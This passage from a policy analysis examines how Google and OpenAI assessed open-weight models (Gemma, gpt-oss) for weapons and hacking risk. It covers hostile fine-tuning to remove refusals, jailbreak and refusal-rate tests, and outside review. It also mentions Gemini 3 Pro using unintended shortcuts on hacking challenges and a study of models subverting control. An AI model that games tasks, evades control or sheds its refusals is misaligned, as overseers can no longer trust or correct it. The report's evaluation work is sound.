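Gemma 2 also completed none of ten self-proliferation tasks. It got through 22 of 45 intermediate steps but failed even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. These figures let an outsider see that the model was poor at autonomous hacking and roughly compare it with Google's closed models.

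Google reported less evidence on CBRN risks. It tested the models with an internal set of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate test on chemical hazards, and reported only that their knowledge was low. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kinds of test and reaches the same conclusion. Google published no score, pass mark or human baseline, so nobody outside the company can check that conclusion or tell whether Gemma 3 had more CBRN knowledge than Gemma 2.

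Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge that multiple-choice tests cover as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. A low score on these tests is therefore fairly reassuring about a model working from memory, but less so about one that can search the web.

Gemma 3 27B nearly matched the closed Gemini 2.0 Pro on MATH, a mathematics test, scoring 89.0% to Gemini's 91.8%. The small model was much weaker at recalling facts, scoring 10.0% on SimpleQA to Gemini's 44.3%. Connecting a small model to a search engine makes up for much of that second gap.

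Google released the weights of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) three months later. The report's safety results cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google reports that models of every size very rarely violated its policies on such content and did better than Gemma 3 in every category.

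"Dangerous content" includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so some of the test prompts may have been about weapons. But a content test measures whether a model gives a forbidden answer, not how good that answer would be, so OpenAI did not rely on refusal rates for gpt-oss.

The rest of the technical report contains no CBRN or cyber results, and neither does Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4. In both documents, Google says that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. If these include the tests Google runs under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google has unpublished results for Gemma 4, but if they are only the content tests, the assurance is much weaker than it sounds.

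Google also writes that it upheld the commitments in the framework. It cites the original 2024 announcement, although version 3.1 was current by July 2026. The Gemma 3 report contains a nearly identical sentence, so the Gemma team may have reused it.

If Gemma 4 does not count as a frontier model and so needs no full assessment, the claim would be true even if Google had done no framework testing of it. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's website linked to a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro but none for Gemma.

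### How much more capable Gemma 4 is

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares the largest Gemma 4 model with the largest Gemma 3 model:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 89.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 110 | 2150 |
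| Terminal Bench Hard (long tasks on a computer's command line) | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| Tau2 retail (using tools to serve customers) | 6.6% | 86.4% |

Part of the gain comes from Gemma 4's new thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers. Google DeepMind notes in the model card that the Gemma 3 scores are without thinking. The table therefore overstates how much the underlying model improved, but it is a fair guide to what someone gets by downloading Gemma 4 instead of Gemma 3.

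The smaller models improved too. Gemma 4 E2B, which can run on a phone, scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Gemma 3 27B, which has roughly ten times as many parameters.

None of these tests measures the ability to make a weapon or attack a network, but Google treated better performance in science and mathematics as a reason to test Gemma 3 for CBRN knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose 8 percentage points from Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, from 34.3% to 42.4%. Gemma 4 31B improved on Gemma 3 by 42 points. If the 8-point increase justified a CBRN test, the 42-point increase was a stronger reason to run one and publish the result.

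Gemma 4 also outscores gpt-oss in a chart on Google's product page, where Gemma 4 31B has an Arena leaderboard rating of 1451 and gpt-oss-120b has 1354. These ratings are based on users' votes and do not show that Gemma 4 is more dangerous, but they make it hard to argue that it was too weak to need the kind of testing that gpt-oss received.

### Judging a small model by a larger one

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google wrote that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". It therefore ran a streamlined set of tests on Gemma 3 and reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk. Google does not repeat this explanation for Gemma 4, but this is the most likely reason for the missing results.

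Google has used similar reasoning for closed models. The outside groups that tested the Gemini 2.5 family for Google examined the Pro model but not the smaller Flash models. A wrong inference about Flash would have mattered less than one about an open-weight model, because Google could still have added protections to Flash.

The reasoning is sound if the larger model lacks a dangerous ability and the smaller one is weaker at everything that ability requires. Expert time is limited, so it makes sense to spend most of it on the model most likely to be dangerous.

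Google's training method also gives the inference some support. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher" model, and says it trained Gemma 4 in a similar way. The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher. But Google doesn't name the teacher, and later reinforcement learning can add skills the teacher lacked.

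Google advertises Gemma 4 as built from Gemini 3 "research and technology", but this does not make it a smaller edition of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. An assessment of Gemini 3 Pro is therefore evidence about Gemma 4 only to the extent that Gemma 4 is less capable.

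Google published enough about Gemma 3 to check this, at least for general ability. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on all ten standard tests in Google's comparison. Google published no such comparison between Gemma 4 and a Gemini model. Gemini 3 Pro is almost certainly stronger than Gemma 4 overall, but a safety argument holds only if it is stronger in each dangerous skill.

Gemma 2 outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro on some of Google's tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at hacking and completed slightly more of the self-proliferation steps, but Gemma 2 scored higher on two tests of spotting flaws in code, PrimeVul (63% to 60%) and SecretPatch (72% to 67%). In a study of how well models build rapport, 75% of participants wanted to speak to Gemma 2 again, compared with 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

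These differences are small, and the PrimeVul scores were close to chance. The inference would have given roughly the right answer in 2024, when both models were far from dangerous in these areas. But if the larger model had been just under a threshold, a difference of a few points in the wrong direction could have mattered.

The closed model also has to be recent. Gemma 4 31B beats Gemini 2.0 Pro, the strongest model in the Gemma 3 comparison, by almost 20 points on GPQA Diamond. Some of that gap is due to the thinking mode, but a finding that Gemini 2.0 Pro was safe would still provide very little evidence that Gemma 4 is safe.

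### What the Gemini tests imply for Gemma 4

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard challenges in a set covering key hacking skills. That put it over Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not over the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections.

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 challenges. The model used an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google had also prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, with several stages of break-in and exploration, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was over the alert threshold but below the CCL.

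If Gemma 4 is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro at hacking, that is decent evidence that it is also below the cyber CCL, because Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of the harder challenges. But Gemma 4 could still exceed the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did despite being a good deal weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. Google could find out by running Gemma 4 on the 12 challenges, for which it already has the software.

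Google found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its answers generally weren't novel or detailed enough to help people with low to medium resources much more than the web would. Outside testers of its chemical and biological knowledge thought it could save time for technically trained users but was of little use to others, and sometimes made them worse off. The evaluation of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels.

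The margin below the CBRN level was uncertain. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that level, but decided after more analysis that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold.

Those results also predate the lower, tracked capability levels that Google introduced on 17 April 2026, 15 days after it released the first Gemma 4 weights. A model below the CBRN CCL may still have reached the new tracked level, so the finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL does not show that either it or Gemma 4 was below the tracked level. Lacombe and Martins announced the 12-billion-parameter model on 3 June, after the change, but Google's published safety results for it do not mention tracked levels.

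If a large model is below a threshold, a weaker one should be too. But if the large model is over the threshold, the weaker one may be on either side, so Google has to test it directly. As closed models improve, they will therefore become less useful as evidence that open ones are safe.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the CCLs and the tracked levels separately, and has sections on independent testing, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. An assessment of the next Gemma that relied on findings about a model like Argon would have to separate what Google learned about that model's abilities from the protection that monitoring and account bans provide.

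### What hostile fine-tuning could change

Google made a serious attempt to bring out Gemini 3 Pro's abilities in its tests. In the hacking tests, the model could run commands, write programs and search the web, and it had 75 attempts at each challenge. But Google does not describe training a version to be dangerous. Omitting this is reasonable for a closed model, since outsiders don't have the weights, but it leaves a gap when the results are used to judge an open model.

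Let S be the small model's score on a test of a dangerous skill, L the large model's score and T the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The inference starts from

S < L < T

but safety after release requires

S + f < T,

where f is the amount that an attacker can add through fine-tuning. The first line guarantees the second only if f is no larger than L − S, the gap between the two models. Suppose T is 60, the large model scores 55 and the small one scores 45. An attacker who adds 8 points gets a model that scores 53, which is still below the large one. An attacker who adds 20 points gets one that scores 65, which is over the threshold, although the original was well behind the large model.

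In OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss, specialised training added little to f, but removing refusals could add a lot. The answer for Gemma 4 therefore depends on how much refusals lowered the scores of the Gemini model used for comparison, and on how much more Gemma 4 would gain from training.

Google ran its content tests on Gemma 4 "without safety filters". Such filters normally sit outside the model, so switching them off does not remove the refusals that Google trained into the weights.

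Google publishes each Gemma 4 model in an instruction-tuned version, which has learned to follow instructions and decline some of them, and a pre-trained version, which has not. An attacker may not need to remove the refusal training, because the pre-trained version lacks it. That version's main protection is the filtering of its training data. Google lists child sexual abuse material and some personal information among the filtered categories, but does not specifically mention weapons. The Hugging Face page for the pre-trained 31B model showed about 803,000 downloads in one month, though automated systems may account for many of them.

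Google also launched Gemini 3 Pro with extra protections in cybersecurity and CBRN, although the model had not reached any CCL. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering what users ask, which gave some protection in case the assessment was wrong. Google could not provide most of these protections for Gemma 4, so anyone who infers from the same assessment that Gemma 4 is safe has less protection if the assessment is wrong.

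### Google's case for lighter testing

Google can point to the small size of its models. Gemma 4 models range from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, whereas the open models rated above Gemma 4 on Arena in June 2026 had between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion. In its reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google argued that each release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were available. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not repeat this argument, although stronger open models were still available.

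Size is only a rough guide to capability, since Gemma 4 31B is barely larger than Gemma 3 27B but far better at almost everything. A small model is also easier to misuse in one respect, because it runs on more accessible hardware. A compressed version of Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, while the larger open models need a server.

With Gemma 3, Farabet and Warkentin set out Google's principle of matching its testing to a model's capabilities. The principle is sensible, since giving a phone-sized model the same examination as Gemini 3 Pro would be wasteful. But it implies more testing for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3, and Google has published less. Google also acknowledged in the Gemma 3 report that releasing weights is irreversible and "requires rigorous risk assessment".

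Google's remaining safeguard is to watch for misuse after release. In March 2025 it said it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. It said it would investigate any reports, work with researchers and developers, and do its own monitoring. For Gemma 4, it says it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", and the model card mentions ways for users to report misuse.

Google does not explain how this monitoring works. It can examine modified versions that people post publicly and follow up on reports, but it cannot examine private copies. By the time Farabet and Lacombe announced the billionth Gemma download, even a very small rate of misuse could have involved thousands of copies. Monitoring could still lead Google to test the next Gemma more thoroughly or withhold it.

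## Who reviews the developer's assessment

The outside experts who reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss improved them, but none of them could have stopped the release.

### Who decided on gpt-oss

OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The group both approves the threat models behind the thresholds and judges whether a model reaches those thresholds. In the model card, OpenAI reports the group's conclusion that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold, but not the group's reasoning.

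Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group consists of OpenAI staff and that the framework does not name them. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal led it. The gpt-oss model card lists more than 120 contributors, including Agarwal and Sam Altman, who as chief executive has the final say under the framework. The group was clearly not independent of the project, although the list does not specify what each person did and so does not show that anyone judged their own work.

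The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees major model releases, according to an update OpenAI (2025) wrote for the Paris AI summit, six months before gpt-oss. OpenAI had announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as chair. Altman left the committee. It is the nearest thing to an outside check with real power, although its members sit on OpenAI's board.

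Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts about the evidence. OpenAI describes their input as one part of what the group considers.

### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method of hostile fine-tuning. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and testing software, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. The results in the draft came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. OpenAI took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss itself.

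OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR, each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the attempts to elicit dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. That is enough time to add or rerun a test, but not to recruit several hundred novices and measure how much the model helps them. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

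METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its public account. The account came out in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI asked for one substantial cut, which METR says did not change its conclusions.

### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI and METR both published tallies:

| | OpenAI's count, all reviewers | METR's count, its own recommendations |
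|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 |
| Adopted | 11 | 8 |
| Urgent recommendations | 12 | 6 |
| Urgent ones adopted | 9 | 5, plus 1 in part |

The two columns are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five, and at most 11 could be urgent. Perhaps OpenAI merged duplicate suggestions from several reviewers. METR also writes that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's recommendations, one more than METR counted.

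The review most affected protocol debugging, the skill the biology finding depends on. OpenAI added training data with deliberate laboratory mistakes, corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had inflated scores, and built TroubleshootingBench. Without the reviewers, the evidence that gpt-oss was below High would have been considerably weaker.

OpenAI explained in the model card why it declined three urgent recommendations. One was to have the model attempt each question several times on every test and pick the best answer. OpenAI had tried this in cybersecurity and expected little gain from repeating it elsewhere. That may be right, but the biology finding had the narrower margin, and a test result there would have been more convincing.

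Reviewers also suggested calculating how well attackers would do if they put most of their questions to a strong closed model and turned to an open one only when the first refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused questions in its tests, most of which are harmless, so an open model would have few refused questions to answer. This is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those tests, but it leaves open how much gpt-oss would help someone whose real requests a closed model would refuse.

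OpenAI also declined to drop ProtocolQA, partly because it considered broader changes to its criteria out of scope for this release. The model card does not explain why OpenAI did not adopt eight less urgent recommendations, though METR received reasons for the ones METR had made.

OpenAI and METR disagree about one of the recommendations listed as adopted. OpenAI writes that it clarified its criteria for High, but METR counted this as only partly done because the thresholds were still private. The passage that OpenAI had METR cut compared the draft and the published study on this point. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR suggested that companies could share their thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

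### Reviewing a method and deciding on a release

Someone who reviews a company's test method can tell the company that the test is too easy. To judge the release, the reviewer would also need to see the final results before the release and know what score counts as dangerous. METR used the published study to check OpenAI's changes, and OpenAI never gave it the thresholds. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, but its findings, like the other reviewers' input, were advice to OpenAI.

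The reviewers had some influence, since a public complaint from METR or SecureBio would have embarrassed OpenAI. But the nondisclosure agreement made it hard for METR to complain quickly. No US or EU law required OpenAI to get anyone's approval before publishing.

Outsiders had even less influence over Gemma. Google makes its release decisions internally too, and it does not appear to have commissioned an outside review of any Gemma model's dangerous capabilities. Its outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro are only indirect evidence about Gemma.

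### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test gpt-oss or Gemma for as long as they like, without the developer's permission or knowledge. This is an advantage over a hosted model, which the developer can change or withdraw and whose filters may hide its capabilities. Still, outsiders can repeat only part of OpenAI's assessment.

| Part of the gpt-oss assessment | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
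| Public benchmarks on the released model | Yes |
| ProtocolQA | Partly: the original multiple-choice questions are public, and OpenAI adapted them |
| Tacit Knowledge | No: OpenAI has kept the questions private |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Partly: anyone can train their own version, but OpenAI's versions, data and training software are private |
| Comparison with an o3 that does not refuse | No: OpenAI has not released that model |
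| The judgement that the scores are below High | No: the thresholds are private |

OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this private. Releasing its fine-tuned biology model would save an attacker most of the work, and published test questions soon end up in the training data of later models. Keeping the thresholds secret is harder to justify, because knowing them would not help anyone make a weapon.

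Replication is also better at refuting OpenAI's finding than at confirming it. If an outside team trained a version of gpt-oss that was clearly better at biology than the version OpenAI trained, it would show that OpenAI had underestimated the worst case. If the team failed, a more skilled one might still succeed. A refutation would also come too late to stop the release, so it could only influence later releases and give defenders some warning.

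The peer-reviewed version of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* also appeared long after people had downloaded the model, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

Google reported no results for weapons or hacking tests of Gemma 4. Outsiders can run these tests and could learn something new about the model, but they could not check Google's own assessment.

### A proposed standard for safety claims

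Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require authors to list every such claim in a paper, describe exactly which version of a model they tested, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

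- Public: the authors release enough material for others to rerun the test. The claim has full support.
- Controlled: the authors show sensitive material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- Restricted: nobody outside sees the material. The authors may mention the result as background, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

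The proposal would cover the gpt-oss study regardless of how much computing power OpenAI used, because it applies to any paper that reports testing whether a model can help with weapons or hack autonomously. For these subjects, the panel would have five to seven members, all of them either staff of government AI institutes or academics with no ties to the developers. Anyone who had worked with the company in the previous five years would have to step aside.

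METR's review resembled controlled disclosure, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, withheld the thresholds from them and approved what METR published. If the thresholds counted as restricted material, OpenAI could report the fine-tuned model's scores but could not cite "below High" as grounds for release. That seems right, because readers cannot check whether a score is below an undisclosed number.

Companies do not need a conference paper to release a model, which weakens the proposal. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a model card and a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, but a company in a hurry can get that review after the release. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers per conference.

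### Amazon's named auditors

Amazon has published an outside verdict on whether a model crosses a threshold, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) names two auditors of the model, which Amazon offers as a hosted service. Nemesys Insights ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and the paper reproduces METR's statement.

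METR judged Amazon's conclusion as well as its method, but says it relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out the possibility that the tests had badly underestimated the model.

Krishna and colleagues, who all work for Amazon, write that external reviewers agree the model is "safe for public release". But METR's statement covers only one of three thresholds and does not mention release. The report names no auditor for cybersecurity.

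An open model could be audited the same way, but Amazon's response to the audit would not work for it. When Nemesys found that Amazon's model improved people's plans for radiological attacks, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring, which do not come with downloaded weights.

### How outside review changed in 2026

By 2026 the US government was influencing how OpenAI released its strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, reports that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and shared their participation with the government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released on 9 July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

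In this case someone outside OpenAI changed the terms of a release, though by asking rather than ordering. A government could make a similar request before an open release, where it would matter more because officials would have only one chance. The company could offer the model as a hosted preview while officials tested it. Anthropic has called for mandatory testing, which would not depend on companies agreeing to cooperate.

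OpenAI has also written rules for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that these include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is normal practice for hosted software, but for an open model it helps only if the assessment comes before release.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its work from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week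 review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

NPR (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the programme did not meet the promise, but welcomed it and considered the four organisations good choices.

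Apollo and Transluce will study how models behave, but the main question about an open release is what other people can make a model do, so their projects would not have tested the central claim about gpt-oss. Having assessors work inside OpenAI would be useful for an open model if their scope included hostile fine-tuning, because they could read the private thresholds and watch the training runs, which METR could not do in 2025. But OpenAI has presented them as evaluators, and they would still need some way to delay a release.

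In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", alleging that they had broken rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, and that one says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them where a test is weak. If employees become more cautious, reviewers of an open model could miss a problem while there is still time to correct it.

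### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to approve a general-purpose model before release. Its duties for developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Most developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model with public weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties if they also publish information on its architecture and use, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training data summary. Google has published such a summary for Gemma 4.

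The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial methods, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also protect the model against attack and report serious incidents.

At the 16-bit precision common in training, each of the H100 chips that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. For the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reports, the upper limit at that precision is therefore

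2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 operations.

This maximum is below the compute threshold, and real training runs achieve well under it. At 40% of the maximum, the total is about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The chips can work twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, but OpenAI would have had to sustain about two-thirds of that higher maximum to cross the threshold, which would be unusually efficient.

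A second method gives an even lower figure. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. The model has 5.13 billion active parameters, so reaching 10^25 operations would take about 325 trillion tokens. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions of tokens". If it used 30 trillion, the total would be about 9 × 10^23 operations.

The published hours may not include everything, because the Act also counts later training and the generation of synthetic data. If the published hours account for 3 × 10^24, OpenAI would have had to use more than twice that amount of additional compute on such work to reach the threshold. So gpt-oss-120b was very probably below it, and the smaller model took just over a tenth as many hours. The second method gives about 2.3 × 10^24 for Gemma 3 27B, which Google trained on 14 trillion tokens. Gemma 4 31B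 would cross the threshold if trained on about 54 trillion tokens.

EU law therefore probably did not require OpenAI to run the tests it used to justify releasing gpt-oss. The threshold is based on computing power, so a small model that was unusually good at biology would also fall below it, although the European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers and demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such a demand could end public access to a hosted model, but it would not remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

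## Evidence since the releases

Outside tests published since August 2025 are mostly consistent with OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss is below the High threshold. But the main tests used gpt-oss as released, not a version trained to be dangerous, and few of them included Gemma.

### What would count as a failure

In biology, the clearest refutation of gpt-oss's below-threshold assessment would be a controlled trial in which novices using a modified version of the model did much better at the relevant laboratory work than novices using the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, it would be a modified version that, without human guidance, carried out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended networks or found and exploited flaws useful to an attacker.

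A serious incident would also be evidence against a below-threshold assessment if investigators traced it to the model and showed that the model made a difference. If a criminal had only asked gpt-oss for textbook facts, the incident would not show that the model had reached the High capability threshold.

An outside team could also show that OpenAI underestimated the worst case without showing that gpt-oss reaches the High threshold. For example, it might fine-tune a version that debugged laboratory protocols far better than OpenAI's did, but still worse than an expert. No outside team appears to have published an attempt to repeat OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning in biology. This is the most important missing test, because OpenAI's researchers listed several ways a real attacker might do better than they did.

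Google's position on Gemma 4 is harder to refute because Google published no weapons or hacking scores that an outsider could contradict. Someone would have to show directly that the model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

### Biology tests of gpt-oss

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a detailed outside test of gpt-oss-120b. Meta wanted to publish the weights of a coding model of its own, and used gpt-oss and two other open models as a baseline for what people could already download. It ran gpt-oss at the highest reasoning setting but did not fine-tune it. Three of the tests came from SecureBio, and OpenAI had used the same three on its hostile fine-tune:

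| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss as released (Meta) | gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 53.6% |
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 47.4% ± 6.2 | 48.8% |
| Virology, text questions only | 22.0% | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 36.4% |

The two companies may have set up the tests somewhat differently, but all of OpenAI's scores are within Meta's margins of error. This agreement supports OpenAI's figures, although Meta had an interest in a high baseline because it wanted to show that its own model added no risk. The agreement also suggests that an attacker needs neither a large budget nor any training to get most of this knowledge out of gpt-oss. The model refused only 3% to 4% of the questions in two other biology tests that Meta developed with outside experts.

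OpenAI had based its below-High finding mainly on the model's weakness at debugging protocols, and Meta's results support that too. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. gpt-oss found 25.0% of these mistakes, and the other three models found between 12.5% and 17.7%. Meta also ran the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, on which all four models scored below human experts.

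In *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio measured how often 52 models refused to answer 398 questions about high-risk and dual-use biology, asking each model every question ten times. gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the time, the highest rate of any open-weight model, and gpt-oss-20b refused 37.1%. GPT-5 refused 73.4% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%.

An ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b therefore gave a substantive answer to just over half of these questions. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct or detailed enough to use, so the result provides little evidence about uplift.

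In OpenAI's tests, the released model scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused them. The difference from the BioTIER results may lie in the wording, since many BioTIER questions are indirect or set in a research scenario. gpt-oss may be better at refusing people who state a harmful purpose. In September 2025, CAISI tested models with overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek R1-0528 answered 94% of them, and a group of American reference models answered 8%. gpt-oss was among the American models in the evaluation, but CAISI gave a single figure for the group.

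Marshall and colleagues also retested four closed models a few weeks later. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen by 15 points, while that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added protections to the service. OpenAI can't add such protections to copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

### Trials with novices

Finding out whether a model helps novices requires comparing novices who have it with novices who don't. No published trial appears to have done this for gpt-oss or Gemma, in either original or modified form. Trials of other models from the same period provide indirect evidence.

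*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use several language models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

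This matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI used o3 as its example of a model below its High threshold. The problems included the SecureBio tests on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss had roughly matched o3. A novice with a modified gpt-oss would therefore probably do much better on them than one with only a search engine. But people in the trial could switch between models, so the result does not show how much o3 contributed.

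The High threshold concerns making a biological threat, which takes more than answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in a real laboratory, where novices attempted five tasks that together represent a model reverse-genetics workflow, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use language models and half to use the internet alone. According to Marshall and colleagues, the trial found no statistically significant overall uplift, with signs of some help on individual tasks.

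The laboratory result is the best evidence that models of gpt-oss's generation are below High, but it is not strong. Most people in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow, so a difference between the groups was hard to detect. For example, if a model doubled the share who finished from 5% to 10% in a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

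Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. If people learn to use models more effectively, the same weights could provide more uplift in a few years than they do now. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests gpt-oss mattered less to novices, who could have got similar help from a closed model at the time.

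Los Alamos National Laboratory has also produced a smaller body of work on AI uplift in hands-on laboratory tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) used ChatGPT and OpenAI's o1, so it provides no evidence specific to gpt-oss.

### Cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss

Outside estimates of gpt-oss's hacking ability vary widely, even on the same benchmark. CAISI scored gpt-oss at 49.5% on Cybench, slightly above Claude Opus 4's 46.9%, but Meta reported that gpt-oss-120b solved only 11 of the 40 challenges, or 27.5%.

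The disagreement may be larger than 22 points. Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which should produce a higher score than a single attempt. But it gave the model only basic tools and stopped each attempt after 15 minutes. Meta also saw "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss gave general advice about a challenge instead of trying to solve it. OpenAI had reported that the original gpt-oss never refused its cyber tests.

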